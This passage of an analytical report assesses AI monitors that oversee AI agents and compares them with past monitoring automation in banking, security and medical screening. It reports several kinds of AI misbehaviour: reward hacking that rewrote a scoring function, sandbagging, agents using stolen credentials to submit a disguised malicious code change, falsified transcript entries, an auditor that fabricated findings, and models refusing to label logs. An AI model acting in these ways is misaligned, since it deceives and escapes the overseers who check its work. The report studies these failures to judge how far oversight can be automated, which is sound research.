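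OpenAI responded by spending more on monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced work to strengthen monitoring and other safeguards across all stages of training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring requires 20% more computing during development. Computers are therefore likely to account for most of the cost of monitoring at this scale, while the number of people reading alerts can stay small.

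### Testing monitors on labelled transcripts

Researchers can measure what a monitor misses only if someone already knows what the transcripts contain. In October 2025, METR published logs of leading models working on its test tasks, with labels from human reviewers who had looked for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used these logs a year later to test five models as auditors. Two, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, had been in METR's original test. The others were the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Hall and Thompson also added a second collection, of risky actions by agents working for ordinary users.

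Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected a different prompt would have prevented the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A company that replaces its monitor with a newer model can't assume the new model will perform the task.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All the auditors flagged a transcript in which an OpenAI model had altered the function that scored its work so that every answer passed, but they missed some subtler cases. The news site OpenTools gives more specific figures in *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*: 98% of reward hacking for GPT-5, and 71% to 81% of sandbagging.

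The sandbagging result is the less reliable of the two because most of those transcripts came from models that researchers had instructed to sabotage a task. The researchers then removed the instruction from the models' written reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different evidence in its transcripts.

OpenTools also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. The ratio is plausible. With a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it implies that about 3.3% of the transcripts contained misbehaviour. The ratio depends on this base rate, so the table applies the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate to 100,000 transcripts at different base rates, starting with the 2% that Zhang found for each behaviour.

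| Transcripts with misbehaviour | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 200 | 196 | 4,990 | 4% |
| 20 | 20 | 4,999 | 0.4% |

The lower rows may become the more realistic ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. As agents cheat less, a larger share of the monitors' flags will be wrong unless the false-alarm rate falls too.

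OpenAI could not have run its monitor at a 5% false-alarm rate, which would have produced about a million false alarms on 20 million trajectories. Its 1,000 moderate alerts would amount to a rate of 0.005% even if all were false. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more misbehaviour through, so the detection rates that Hall and Thompson found do not apply to a monitor that raises so few alerts.

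Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of that kind can correct for known errors. If a monitor has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, then:

real share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the monitor flags 7% of all transcripts, including 98% of those with misbehaviour (s) and 5% of those without (f). The real share with misbehaviour is then about 2.2%, and nobody has to check individual flags to calculate this. But a small error in f changes the result substantially. The real share would be 3.2% if f were 4%, and 1.1% if f were 6%. When misbehaviour is rare, even its overall share is hard to measure without people checking a sample.

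Human reviewers supplied the correct answers, as in Bretton AI's test of money-laundering investigations, so any cheating that a monitor flagged but the reviewers missed would count as a false alarm.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident also let outside investigators use AI monitors on a real case. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how they worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Around 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges, and about 700 went on to join the attack.

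Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Even if they averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 35 working years, to read them all. The investigators instead used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of further agents. They estimate that the computing cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered. That is roughly $300 per transcript, or $6 for each hour a person would have spent reading.

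The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and their reports were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

METR gives three reasons to doubt the results. The first is that the agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

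Bias was harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *more* concerning than it was, citing other agents' approval as one reason.

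The investigators also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they were using to investigate the attack, had deliberately deceived them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. But no human team could have covered the material in the time available, so the realistic alternative to using agents was a much smaller investigation.

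The investigators did measure reliability where they could. They reconstructed when each action happened and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, which suggested that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Small checks like these are practical even when there is too much material to read in full. They work best for simple facts such as times and authorship, but the bias METR describes affected judgements about intent.

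### How well people oversee agents

METR complained about unreliable AI reviewers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable people are by having 36 participants complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect: it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

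Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether they had caught a defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

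A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a monitor that rarely raises an alarm will do little to keep its human reviewers attentive.

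These results may overstate how well human oversight works. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People would probably check less in ordinary work, where serious faults are rarer. But nothing important depended on the code, and a programmer might be more careful with a real product.

The 39% can't be fairly compared with the auditors' near-perfect detection of reward hacking because the tasks were too different. The participants had to find an honest mistake in code, while the auditors were looking for cheating in transcripts that sometimes included the agent's own account of it. Breast screening researchers were able to compare people with software by giving both the same images. A similar test with transcripts would need independent knowledge of what each agent had done.

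Interviews suggest why silent defects get through. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. They had trouble reviewing code they had not written, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, a shortcut that saves time but fails in the situation that Dissanayake's team created.

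Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI wears down the attention, expertise and habit of critical thinking that an overseer needs. Agents that repeatedly ask for permission also cause "approval fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues add that because companies train models on people's reactions, careless approval could teach future agents that bad work is acceptable.

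Their remedies include pauses that make the user think, interfaces that help people regain an understanding of what an agent is doing, rotating staff before they tire, and practice that maintains skills. The argument extends one Bainbridge made in 1983. Most of the evidence for long-term decline comes from other kinds of automation or from AI use in general, and the programming experiment was too short to test for such decline. Participants improved within a single session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. People who oversee agents at work may rarely get feedback that quickly.

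None of these studies measured how much time organisations spend on oversight. Anthropic reportedly found that managing and checking agents rose from 10% to 22% of its agent sessions in six months. If that is right and the total number of sessions also grew, the number of oversight sessions more than doubled. But the figures don't show how much of the oversight people did themselves or how long it took them. People may have spent more time checking, or they may have handed agents checks that they used to do themselves.

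### How the job compares with earlier monitoring work

AI monitors have an easier task than earlier monitoring systems in one respect. Nearly everything an agent does inside a computer is already text or easily becomes text, which language models read well, so checking an alert doesn't require phoning a cardholder or taking another X-ray. A transcript can also include the agent's explanation of what it is trying to do, which a payment record lacks.

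That advantage depends on the text being honest and complete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Like security logs, transcripts also omit some facts, such as whether a manager gave permission in a conversation.

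Monitors are also improving faster than earlier detection software did. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and uncover behaviours that the researchers had planted. After training, it matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on their overall measure. A smaller model costs less to run, so the same budget can cover more transcripts.

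In the researchers' first attempts, rewarding the auditor for alarming findings taught it to fabricate them. Rewarding it for identifying the planted behaviour led it to assert conclusions it had not established. Reward hacking therefore also occurs in the models that companies train to look for it. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, and the training had to include harmless models to keep false alarms low. The final auditor scored above 99% on avoiding false alarms. But the test involved interviewing models rather than reading logs, and researchers had chosen the behaviours.

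Progress in AI improves the agents as well as the monitors. In experiments that METR (2026) summarised in February, agents pursued a second, unrelated task alongside the assigned one, and another model tried to detect this. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. An AI company that adopts a better monitor and better agents together may therefore see no gain in accuracy. Bank fraud monitoring is different because fraudsters, although they also adapt, do not get their methods from the company that supplies the bank's software.

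The most unusual feature of AI monitoring is that the monitor and the agent may share blind spots because they come from the same company or run on the same model. In the Stockholm screening study, a radiologist and an AI system did well together because they missed different cancers. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the opposite, though a few anecdotes cannot show how much the errors overlap. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models judge others from the same company too leniently.

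| Stage | AI monitors of AI agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Works in tests | Yes for reward hacking, less well for sandbagging, with many false alarms |
| Works in the field | Partly, with gaps in coverage and an unknown number of misses |
| Is widely adopted | For internal coding agents at OpenAI, not shown for companies in general |
| Cuts human hours per item | Yes compared with reading transcripts in full, which few people did |
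| Cuts total human hours | Not shown |
| Removes the human from the decision | Yes for transcripts that the monitor passes |

The last row applies to nearly all the transcripts at OpenAI, but for most of them there was never a human decision to remove.

Finally, the number of items to monitor grows with the use of AI. A company can multiply its monitoring workload tenfold as soon as it has the computing power to run more agents, which a screening programme cannot do. If most flags are false, the human work of checking them grows roughly in proportion to both the number of transcripts and the false-alarm rate. With ten times as many transcripts, OpenAI's seven moderate alerts a day would become about 70. To keep the work constant, the company would need to cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its previous level without missing more of the real cases.

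## Which signs separated real automation from hype

The seven older promises to automate monitoring work had very different outcomes. The table lists each promise, its deadline and the furthest of the six stages its software had reached by late 2026.

| Case | Promise | By when | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection | Software would spot break-ins, including new kinds, in real time (1987) | No date | Widely adopted, for known attacks |
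| Autonomous security operations | A centre would run without people | Within three years, according to 56% of organisations in one survey | Human removed, for reported emails that an agent clears |
| Computer-aided detection (CAD) | Radiologists would notice cancers they had missed (1998) | No date | Widely adopted, with no gain in accuracy |
| Replacement of radiologists | Software would read better, so hospitals should stop training radiologists (2016) | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Fewer hours per item, for some tasks |
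| AI readers in breast screening | Software would take over part of double reading (2021) | No date | Fewer hours per item, with 33% to 44% fewer readings |
| Card fraud | Software would score payments as they happened (1992) | On installation | Human removed, for declining a payment |
| Money laundering | A learned model would find more crime with fewer alerts (2021) | No date | Fewer hours per item, by banks' own accounts |

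Only two of the promises had a deadline years ahead, and both were to automate a whole job. Hospitals still need radiologists after ten years, and no one has yet demonstrated an autonomous security centre.

Card fraud detection and AI readers are the clear successes because, in routine use, the software took over either the decision or at least a third of the human work on each item. CAD, intrusion detection and the replacement of radiologists fell well short of what people had promised. Security operations and money laundering detection fall in between because the gains either cover a small part of the work or are supported only by companies' own reports.

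### Eight signs tested against the record

A sign helps a forecaster only if it is visible early and differs between successes and failures. The next table scores eight candidate signs, where possible using evidence from before the outcome was clear. The bottom row gives the totals, with two points for "yes" and one for "partly". Weighting the signs equally is arbitrary, so small differences in the totals mean nothing.

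| Sign | Card fraud | AI readers | Security centres | Intrusion detection | CAD | Laundering | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ground truth | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Field trial with outcomes that matter | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Tolerable precision at the real base rate | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Cheap, reversible errors | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
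| Rules allow a decision without a human | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Payment for results, not use | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Measured fall in human hours | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Claim about a task, not an occupation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Points | 14 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Security centres score "partly" so often because reported emails meet most of the conditions and other alerts don't.

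Tolerable precision and payment for results completely separated the two successes from the other five cases. But what counts as tolerable depends on how long a flag takes to check. Mellon Bank's investigators found one fraud for every 30 calls, a precision of about 3%. US banks filed one report for every 25 laundering alerts, a slightly better 4%. If a call takes five minutes and a laundering alert takes an hour, investigators spend two and a half hours per fraud found but 25 hours per report, before anyone starts writing it. The figure to ask for is therefore human time per real case, which is the time per flag divided by precision.

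How automation is paid for matters because it determines who has a reason to notice when it fails. A bank loses money when it declines the wrong payments, and a screening programme that buys AI to save readings can check whether the number of readings fell. US clinics, however, earned the same CAD fee whether or not the software found anything.

A good field trial and a measured fall in hours also came close to separating real automation from hype. The fall in hours is a partly circular sign, since a fall in hours per item is itself one of the stages. It is useful for prediction only when one organisation has measured the fall and the forecast is about others, as when Mellon's results came out years before most large card issuers had such software.

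AI readers and CAD had the same biopsies and cancer registries as ground truth, so its availability can't explain why AI readers succeeded where CAD failed. But those records did let researchers discover that CAD wasn't working. Where ground truth is missing, as with money laundering, a product can disappoint for decades without anyone being able to prove it. I would therefore treat missing ground truth as a warning, though having it doesn't guarantee that the automation will work.

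Whether errors were minor and reversible depended as much on how people and software shared the work as on the work itself. A missed cancer is serious and irreversible, but in the Scandinavian programmes a radiologist still read every mammogram, so a miss by the software was seldom final.

Whether rules allowed automation was the least useful sign. Companies were free to let intrusion detectors block traffic, but many chose not to. Screening programmes kept a radiologist in every decision and still cut readings by a third or more. Rules affect whether software can reach the last stage of automation but have little effect on the earlier stages.

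Both promises to automate a whole occupation fell short. Promises to automate a single task are easier to test, but several of those fell short too.

The signs don't fit even these seven cases perfectly. Laundering models scored below intrusion detection and CAD, yet the banks report that they got further. Either the signs are wrong about laundering or the banks overstate how well the models worked, and nobody outside the banks can tell which.

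### Popular signs that did not discriminate

Some widely adopted tools failed and others succeeded. Two that failed were computer-aided detection (CAD), which US clinics used on 83% of screening mammograms in the registries, and intrusion detection, which 73% of surveyed organisations had bought by 2002. Falcon, the card-fraud software, succeeded and was also widespread. AI readers saved a great deal of work, but in only a few programmes.

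Spending is no better at separating real automation from hype, because large budgets show only that buyers want a problem solved. American insurers paid over $400 million a year for CAD, far more than the $250,000 to $2 million that a bank paid for Falcon.

A test's design was a better guide to performance in the field than its score. Good benchmark scores preceded nearly every disappointment, including the artificial Air Force network and the chest X-ray program of 2017. Results from the 1994 card-fraud test, in which fraud was as rare as in real life, held up much better in the field.

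Vendors publish flattering case studies for both working and failing products. Suppose 95% of working products and 90% of failing ones have such a case study. Finding one should then multiply a forecaster's odds that the product works by only 1.06. HNC's claim that Falcon paid for itself within a year was plausible, but a buyer in 1993 could not have known from the claim alone whether it was true.

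Gartner put both intrusion detection and scripted security playbooks in the "trough of disillusionment" of its hype cycle. Intrusion detection became a standard tool, while playbooks largely disappeared as a separate product.

### Automated reading of cervical smears

The signs came from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they need to be tested on other cases. One is the automated reading of Pap smears. A clinician scrapes cells from the cervix onto a glass slide, and a specially trained laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches them under a microscope for changes that could become cancer. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears* (Bengtsson and Malm, 2014) reports that a slide holds a few hundred thousand cells and takes five to ten minutes to read. An early American machine, the Cytoanalyzer, found something suspicious on every slide because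 clumps of blood cells and overlapping normal cells resembled malignant ones, and the project failed in the early 1960s.

By 1990 laboratories that read Pap smears badly wanted a machine that worked. Inspectors had caught some of them misreading about a fifth of slides, and a federal rule limited each worker to 80 slides a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests* reported that pay for qualified staff in the Los Angeles area had risen from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000 in two years. Two small companies promised machines that would help. Neuromedical Systems said its PAPNET would be in laboratories from that summer and would show a cytotechnologist the 64 worst-looking cells on each slide, for $5 a smear. It claimed that PAPNET had never missed a cancerous smear in the company's own tests. NeoPath's AutoPap would sort slides into normal and suspicious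 by itself, for under $1 each.

The FDA began approving automated Pap smear products in September 1995, but none of these first products replaced manual screening, according to In Vivo (1996). In December 1997 laboratories could still use PAPNET and AutoPap only to recheck smears that a person had already read as negative, according to the CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. This added work, as computer-aided detection later did in US breast screening. A study summarised in JAMA's *Automated Pap Smear Screening May Be Cost-Prohibitive* (1998) found that PAPNET made testing slightly more accurate at 20 to 30 times the cost.

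Investors valued Neuromedical, the maker of PAPNET, at $400 million when it went public in 1995. It filed for bankruptcy in March 1999, and a competitor bid about $12 million for its intellectual property (In Vivo, *Demise of a Wall Street Star*). PAPNET's best result appeared the following month. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (Bosanquet, 1999) tested it as a first reader and found that the average time to screen and report a smear fell from 10.4 minutes to 3.9, with almost the same sensitivity. *Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* (Kmietowicz, 1999) reported that British laboratories could have the system by the end of the year. More than a decade later, British screening still relied on people reading whole slides.

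AutoPap did better, winning FDA approval in 1998 to read slides first after a prospective study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that it could clear up to 25% of slides as normal, leaving people to screen the rest. AutoPap's maker, NeoPath, agreed to merge with its rival AutoCyte in June 1999 (AutoCyte, *Form 8-K*, 1999), and AutoPap became FocalPoint.

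Laboratories were slow to buy automated Pap screening. In August 2000 the trade publisher Dark Intelligence Group wrote that they had yet to embrace the technology in any meaningful way. Six years later, *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) reported that the large Kaiser laboratory in California was filing about a fifth of its slides without human review, which its director called "a godsend" during a staff shortage. But a Kentucky laboratory using a competing system had seen no large gain in productivity. At a hospital whose volume had dropped from over 35,000 smears a year to 6,000 or 7,000, the maintenance contract had become hard to justify. In 2010, only 32% of laboratories responding to a survey used image-assisted screening (Crothers, Darragh and colleagues, 2016, *Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices*).

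The best evidence on whether laboratories should have adopted these systems is a British randomised trial with cervical samples from 72,837 women. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared ordinary slide reading with reading assisted by FocalPoint or its main competitor, which direct the reader to suspicious areas. Staff read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the software but found 8% fewer of the serious precancerous changes and cancers. In most of the missed cases, the software had displayed the abnormal cells and the person had passed over them. Staff also found the assisted work more monotonous. The cost per case found was almost identical, and the researchers advised against adopting the systems.

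FocalPoint's other function, identifying slides that need no human review, did well in the trial. It marked 22% of slides this way, and they contained only 3.1% of the serious abnormalities detected in the trial. Serious disease was therefore about a seventh as common among these slides as among slides in general. Letting the software decide alone on the easiest fifth of slides worked better than having it help a person review the rest.

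The productivity figures for assisted reading may also have been too high to be safe. ASCP (2012), a professional society for pathologists and laboratory staff, told a federal advisory committee that the permitted maximum of 170 to 200 assisted slides a day might significantly reduce sensitivity. A fall in hours per item is a good sign only if someone also measures how many problems are missed at the faster pace.

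### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if untreated. Screening requires a photograph of each retina and a decision on whether to send the patient to an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to make that decision without a doctor. In a prospective trial with 900 primary care patients, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a false-alarm rate of 9.3%.

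Forecasters using the eight signs would have been optimistic. If about 12% of people screened have disease that warrants referral, as in England, roughly 57% of the system's referrals would be correct. A false alarm leads to one visit to a specialist, and yearly screening gives another chance to catch missed disease. The American Diabetes Association endorsed autonomous screening in its 2020 standards of care, and a national quality measure began to count it as a completed eye examination, as *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* explains. A billing code followed in January 2021.

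Clinics rarely used AI to detect diabetic retinopathy. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes a search of records from 62 US healthcare organisations. From 2021 to 2023, AI accounted for 3,440 of 154,136 cases of diabetic eye imaging, and about 0.09% of patients with diabetes received it. The rate of AI imaging barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023, while remote imaging read by people nearly tripled. The organisations were not a representative sample, and the count ends in 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that figure does not show how often they use it.

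The obstacle was cost rather than accuracy. Eyes On Eyecare's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025) describes a review of 17 studies in which EyeArt, a competing product, detected 95% of referable disease with a false-alarm rate of 19%. The reviewers blamed the cost of cameras and of connecting the software to clinics' records. In 2023 the national payment for an AI examination was $40.28, compared with $29.14 when a doctor interpreted the images. Medicare paid much less for CAD, but radiology clinics were already taking mammograms, whereas a primary care clinic has to buy a camera and find someone to operate it.

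Patients seem to benefit where clinics offer the test. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, all those offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), a study of 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins, linked AI screening to more at-risk patients reaching eye care. These are gains in coverage, and they probably increase specialists' total workload.

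Scotland's national screening programme introduced software as the first grader in 2011, with people grading only the images it flagged. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* reports that this reduced manual grading by more than 35%. Scotland already employed graders, so the software could save their time from the first day.

England also employs graders, and evaluations there have found that software could cost-effectively replace the first grader. But Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that programmes outside Scotland have not widely adopted such software. One difficulty may be choosing a product. In a test of eight approved systems on 201,438 English screening visits, the false alarm rate among people with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. The best system would have removed 77% of visits from the human queue, and the worst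 26%. Regulatory approval is therefore weak evidence that a product raises tolerably few false alarms.

### Where the signs mispredicted

The table shows scores for PAPNET and AutoPap at their first important uses, and for eye screening when US clinics could first bill for it.

| Sign | PAPNET for rechecking, 1996 | AutoPap as first reader, 1998 | US eye screening, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ground truth | Partly | Partly | Partly |
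| Field trial with outcomes that matter | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerable precision at the real base rate | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cheap, reversible errors | Partly | No | Partly |
| Rules allow a decision without a human | No | Partly | Yes |
| Payment for results, not use | No | Partly | No |
| Measured fall in human hours | No | Partly | No |
| Claim about a task, not an occupation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
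| Points | 4 | 9 | 10 |

PAPNET's low score fits its failure, and AutoPap's middling score fits a product that cleared a fifth of slides in a minority of laboratories. The score was clearly wrong about eye screening, which rated nearly as high as AI readers in breast screening and reached the last stage on the six-stage scale, but for so few patients that it hardly changed the work. Payment and precision were the two signs that had separated the original cases perfectly, but here only payment pointed to the right outcome.

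PAPNET also shows that good signs can come too late. By April 1999 it had a good trial and a large fall in reading time, but its maker was already bankrupt. *Computational Cytology* (Lew, Wilbur and Pantanowitz, 2020) lists reimbursement, workflow changes, learning curves and staff apprehension among the factors that helped or hindered automated smear reading. The eight signs include hardly any of these, and they also leave out the possibility that a different test makes the monitoring less necessary. Between 2012 and 2015 the FDA approved a test for human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer, as a first screen in place of the smear.

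Both new cases suggest a ninth sign, which is whether the software takes over hours of work that someone already pays for. It did so in Scottish eye screening, Scandinavian breast screening and AutoPap's primary use, but not in US eye screening, US clinics with CAD, or laboratories that used PAPNET for rechecking. England's eye programme is an exception, with paid graders and good evidence but no wide adoption. Because this sign was drawn from the outcomes of these cases, it needs testing on others.

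### How little seven cases can prove

Suppose a sign is unrelated to success but happens to be present in two of the seven original cases. The chance that those two are the successes is 1 in 21. With eight such signs, the chance that at least one matches the successes exactly is about 32%. The chance of two exact matches, as in the table, is only about 5%. But this calculation assumes that the signs are independent and that the scorer doesn't know how each case ended. Anyone filling in the table today knows the outcomes, and that knowledge could influence entries such as "partly". The same problem affects the two later cases, whose outcomes are also public.

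The cases are not a random sample either. They are famous or unusually well documented, and failures that nobody studied are missing. They also overlap: three concern medical images, including two that concern the same kind of image, two concern the same banks, and two concern the same security teams. The designers of AI-reader trials also knew what had gone wrong with CAD. Seven cases from three fields may therefore provide little more evidence than three independent ones. That is enough to suggest what to ask about a new promise, but not to estimate how much weight each answer deserves.

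### AI monitors on the same signs

| Sign | AI monitors, late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quick ground truth | No | Outside planted tests, companies seldom learn what a monitor missed |
| Field trial with outcomes that matter | No | OpenAI has reported alerts from routine use but no miss rate |
| Tolerable precision at the real base rate | Partly | OpenAI's strict threshold produced few alerts, while the settings in outside tests would produce a flood |
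| Cheap, reversible errors | Partly | Pausing a harmless agent costs little, but missing a break-in can cost a lot |
| Rules allow a decision without a human | Yes | Nobody needs a licence to check an agent's work |
| Payment for results, not use | Partly | Companies benefit from monitors that work, but outsiders bear some of the harm when they fail |
| Measured fall in human hours | No | Published studies give no hours before and after |
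| Claim about a task, not an occupation | Partly | Flagging reward hacking is a task, while overseeing AI is a whole job |
| Points | 6 | |

AI monitors score six points, close to intrusion detection and a little below security operations centres. On the ninth sign, reviewing code differs from reading transcripts. Developers are already paid to review the code that agents write, so a monitor that did this reliably could save time immediately. Hardly anyone reads full transcripts, so a monitor for those extends coverage and adds flags that someone has to check.

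Some of these scores could change quickly if a company planted known misbehaviour in its ordinary agent traffic, then published the share its monitor caught and the hours its reviewers spent. This would provide fast ground truth and measure human work, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that testers think to plant.

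## Current forecasts of AI overseeing AI, and how far to discount them

The most clearly quantified forecast about AI monitors is about sales. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that "guardian agents", AI systems that review other AI systems' output, track their actions, or block harmful ones, would make up at least 10% to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Gartner analyst Avivah Litan argued that companies would need them because people cannot keep up with many agents communicating at high speed. In a Gartner poll of 147 heads of IT that May, only 28% had deployed any agents.

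Gartner added more forecasts in a February 2026 market guide. IT Brew (2026) reported that companies were spending less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents, and that Gartner expected that share to reach 5% to 7% by 2028. Gartner also expected guardian agents to let more than 70% of companies drop about half of the older security systems protecting their agents by 2029. The guide described current deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

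These figures are hard to reconcile. AgilePoint, a vendor that gives away copies of Litan and Plummer's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026), advertises the guide's projection of a market worth over $3 billion by 2030, growing by 46% a year. Four years of such growth would multiply spending by about 4.5, but a rise from under 1% of agent spending in 2026 to at least 10% in 2030 would multiply the market's share by more than ten. Both can be true only if total spending on agents falls by more than half, yet AgilePoint's summary describes the number of agents per company as exploding. Gartner may have defined the market differently each time, or lowered its expectations after June 2025. Either way, it is unclear what would count as the forecast coming true.

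### What a market share leaves out

Even a precise market share would not measure hours of human work or reliability. Two companies that each spend 12% of their agent budget on guardian agents would count equally towards Gartner's forecast, even if one halves the time its staff spend checking agents and the other hires extra staff to deal with false alarms.

OpenAI may already have passed the forecast share inside its own research environment. In August 2026, it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, or about 17% of the combined total (20 out of 120). That estimate doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitors missed or how long employees spent on alerts. Clinics also spent heavily on computer-aided detection for mammograms without finding more cancers.

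Gartner's undated article *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* came closer to a claim about human work. In it, Gartner predicts that guardian agents will "disrupt" human-in-the-loop monitoring by 2029 and reduce the number of things a person has to review. The article gives no amounts, and people's workload depends on them. If agents' actions grow tenfold and guardian agents clear 80% of them, people who used to review every action will have twice as many to review as before. Someone also has to monitor the guardian agents. IT Brew quotes the market guide's warning that supervisory agents could introduce new errors unless companies monitor them independently.

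Several companies profit if buyers believe these forecasts. Gartner sells advice about the category it named. Orchid Security, which sells access controls for AI agents, wrote the Hacker News article about the guide, and Bigeye's *Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (2026) advertises that Gartner listed Bigeye as a vendor. The forecast could still be right, and promoting it may even help it come true, because IT managers who read that everyone will soon buy guardian agents are more likely to buy some, though this wouldn't lower the agents' false-alarm rate.

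### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan

AI companies have set target dates for automating safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says such a system could also research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. In August, OpenAI had said it expected models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models, but it gave no date and did not define "most".

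The researcher goal followed an easier one that OpenAI says it met on time, by its own measurements. By September 2026 it wanted an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Meeting that goal didn't show how much human attention the system still needed. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly points out that the 3.1 agent-workdays OpenAI logged for each human workday count the work handed to agents, not the researchers replaced.

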